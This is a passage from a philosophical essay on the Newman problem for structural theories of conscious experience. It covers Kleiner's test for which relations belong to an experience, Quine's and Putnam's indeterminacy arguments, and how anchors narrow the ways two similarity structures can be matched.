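Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, argues that many claims about the structure of experience have this problem. Researchers often require only that the items be experiences and that a relation with the right form exist between them. Any set with enough items meets the second requirement.

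With people, we can avoid the problem by pointing out the relation, for example by asking someone to attend to how similar two patches look. Kleiner argues that this doesn't work for animals, which lack a suitable language, or for language models, which don't use words as we do. A theory that applies to them has to specify the relation in some other way.

Kleiner's main example is integrated information theory, which assigns a system an elaborate structure but doesn't explain which part of it corresponds to which aspect of experience. Hendren and colleagues, by contrast, believe that the theory solves Newman's problem, because each experience has a structure of its own that explains its relations to others. But even if the causes and effects in a brain are definite, we still need a reason to identify one pattern of them with red and another with the sound of a flute.

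Kob offers a simpler reply for similarity ratings. He argues that researchers look for a specific relation, because they compare how similar experiences are with how similar patterns of brain activity are. Likewise, participants in the 93-color study rated how different two colors looked. People with typical color vision and color-blind people both rated 93 colors, so a claim that depended only on the number of items would have been true of both groups. Yet their structures didn't match, which shows that specifying the relation makes a difference.

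Specifying the relation is harder for networks because there are many distance measures to choose from. Kob acknowledges the same difficulty for brain activity. Trying one measure after another until a network matches people comes close to writing the list of distances by hand. Choosing the measure in advance prevents this, but doesn't show that the measure is right.

Others try to solve the problem by limiting which relations count. Lyre relies on relations in space and time, because these carry over from the world into the nervous system. If two flashes are a second apart, the responses they trigger in the eye are also about a second apart. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to count only "natural" relations, which exclude the one between the cup, the lake and the Tuesday. Kleiner objects that what scientists regard as natural can change, and that experience doesn't come with mathematical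 relations already in it.

Kleiner's solution is to test a relation by changing the experience. Suppose you look at a red patch and an orange one and notice how similar they are. You still notice that similarity if the patches change to two others that are equally similar, but not if they change to red and blue. The relation then counts as part of your experience, because something you experience remains when the relation holds and disappears when it doesn't. Nothing you experience changes in this way with the relation between the cup, the lake and the Tuesday. The earlier paper *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023) introduced this test, partly because the usual criteria allow two incompatible structures to describe the same experience.

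This solution is compatible with label-free matching if each degree of similarity is treated as a separate relation. Kleiner proves that a single relation can't pass the test if its only automorphism leaves every item in place, yet a structure with a unique match has only that automorphism. Separate relations can each have others. For grays at 0, 1 and 3, the relation "1 apart" holds only between the first two, so exchanging them preserves it. "2 apart" and "3 apart" each allow a different exchange. No exchange preserves all three relations, so the complete structure can still have a unique match, which Kleiner's test allows because it applies to each relation separately.

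### From colors to words

Philosophers of language have debated a similar question about what words refer to. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage of a rabbit's life". Pointing doesn't show which one is meant, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at one of its stages.

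The linguist could ask whether the ears and the tail are the same gavagai, but would first have to translate "same". If a speaker says yes, "gavagai" could mean "rabbit", or "rabbit part" if the word we took for "same" means "belonging to the same rabbit". One change in the translation compensates for the other. Similarly, a person with scrambled colors would give normal ratings if their sense of similarity were scrambled to compensate.

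Hilary Putnam generalized the point in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Suppose a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. We reinterpret English by swapping the cat with the cherry and the mat with the tree, so that "cat" refers to the cherry and "mat" refers to the tree. "On" now holds between two things exactly when the old "on" held between the things they were swapped with. "The cat is on the mat" is still true, because the old "on" holds between the cat and the mat. If we adjust every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value. This works for any rearrangement of the things in the world, so the truth of all our sentences doesn't determine what even one word refers to.

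The argument works for every rearrangement because the relations change along with the things. If we keep "on" fixed, the exchange preserves the truth of the sentence only if the cherry is on the tree. More generally, the only rearrangements that survive are automorphisms, which leave all the fixed relations unchanged. Label-free matching keeps the relation fixed in this way, so automorphisms are the only rearrangements it can't rule out. Newman and Putnam describe what happens when nothing fixes the relations.

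An obvious reply is that causes fix what words refer to. We learn and use "cat" because of cats, not cherries. Putnam answered that we could reinterpret the word "cause" too. David Lewis and others objected that this confuses causation with our theory of it. On their view, reference depends on cats actually causing our use of "cat", whether or not we can say so in words that nobody could reinterpret.

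Lyre gives an example of why structure alone isn't enough for representation. A map of nerve cells in someone's brain might happen to have the same layout as a crater on the Moon, but it wouldn't represent that crater if the person had never had contact with it or used the resemblance. A perfect match between two conceptual systems could also be a coincidence, although that becomes less likely with many items and detailed relations.

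Some people think that a concept gets its meaning entirely from its relations to other concepts. Kob describes the objection that no two people would then share any meanings, because their webs of concepts always differ somewhere. Goldstone and Rogosky addressed this objection with their matching program, ABSURDIST. Each concept can have a best counterpart in another web even if the two webs differ, and their simulations showed that the relations within each web can be enough to find these counterparts.

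But Goldstone and Rogosky did not conclude that links to the world are unnecessary. In their simulations, relations and outside information worked better together than either did alone. Through relations, what we learn about one concept also helps us match others. For example, knowing that two people use "dog" for the same animals helps us match "wolf" between them, because it is close to "dog" in both systems.

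### How much a few anchors settle

An anchor is an item whose partner in the other system we already know. It rules out every automorphism that would move it. The table shows how many perfect pairings remain between two identical structures:

| Items | No anchor | One anchor | Two neighboring anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three evenly spaced grays, starting with the darkest | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four corners of a square | 8 | 2 | 1 |
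| 14 evenly spaced hues on a circle | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| Ten items, all equally far apart | 3,628,800 | 362,880 | 40,320 |

Two anchors are enough to match all 14 hues, because the distances between hues determine the other 12 matches. When all distances are equal, each anchor determines only its own match, so matching ten items would take nine anchors.

The choice of anchors also matters. Anchoring the middle gray doesn't help, since it stays in place when the other two swap. Anchoring two opposite corners of the square leaves the same two pairings as anchoring one.

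People can anchor words by attending to the same thing. Taniguchi and colleagues mention this joint attention as one explanation of how speakers come to understand each other. If two people have swapped the meanings of "cup" and "bowl", they can discover the swap when one of them points at a cup and names it. But as the rabbit example shows, pointing works only if both people already divide the world in roughly the same way. It distinguishes a cup from a bowl much more easily than a cup from a stage in a cup's existence.

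A shared object doesn't provide an anchor for comparing experiences. Two people looking at the same tomato can learn that they both call it "red". But to use the tomato as an anchor for their experiences, they would have to know that it looks the same to both of them, which is the question they started with.

Links between the senses might help rule out inverted experiences. Lyre argues that color inversion would conflict with other experience because dark objects absorb more heat than light ones. But as with calling red "warm", a person with inverted experiences could have learned the opposite connection. The conflict would arise only if the connection were built into the brain.

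Kawakita and colleagues suggest collecting similarity ratings across the senses, such as between a musical tone and a color, because more relations identify an experience more precisely. These ratings could remove symmetries that color has on its own. They wouldn't provide a fixed point for comparing two people's experiences, though, because we don't know whether the tone sounds the same to both people either.
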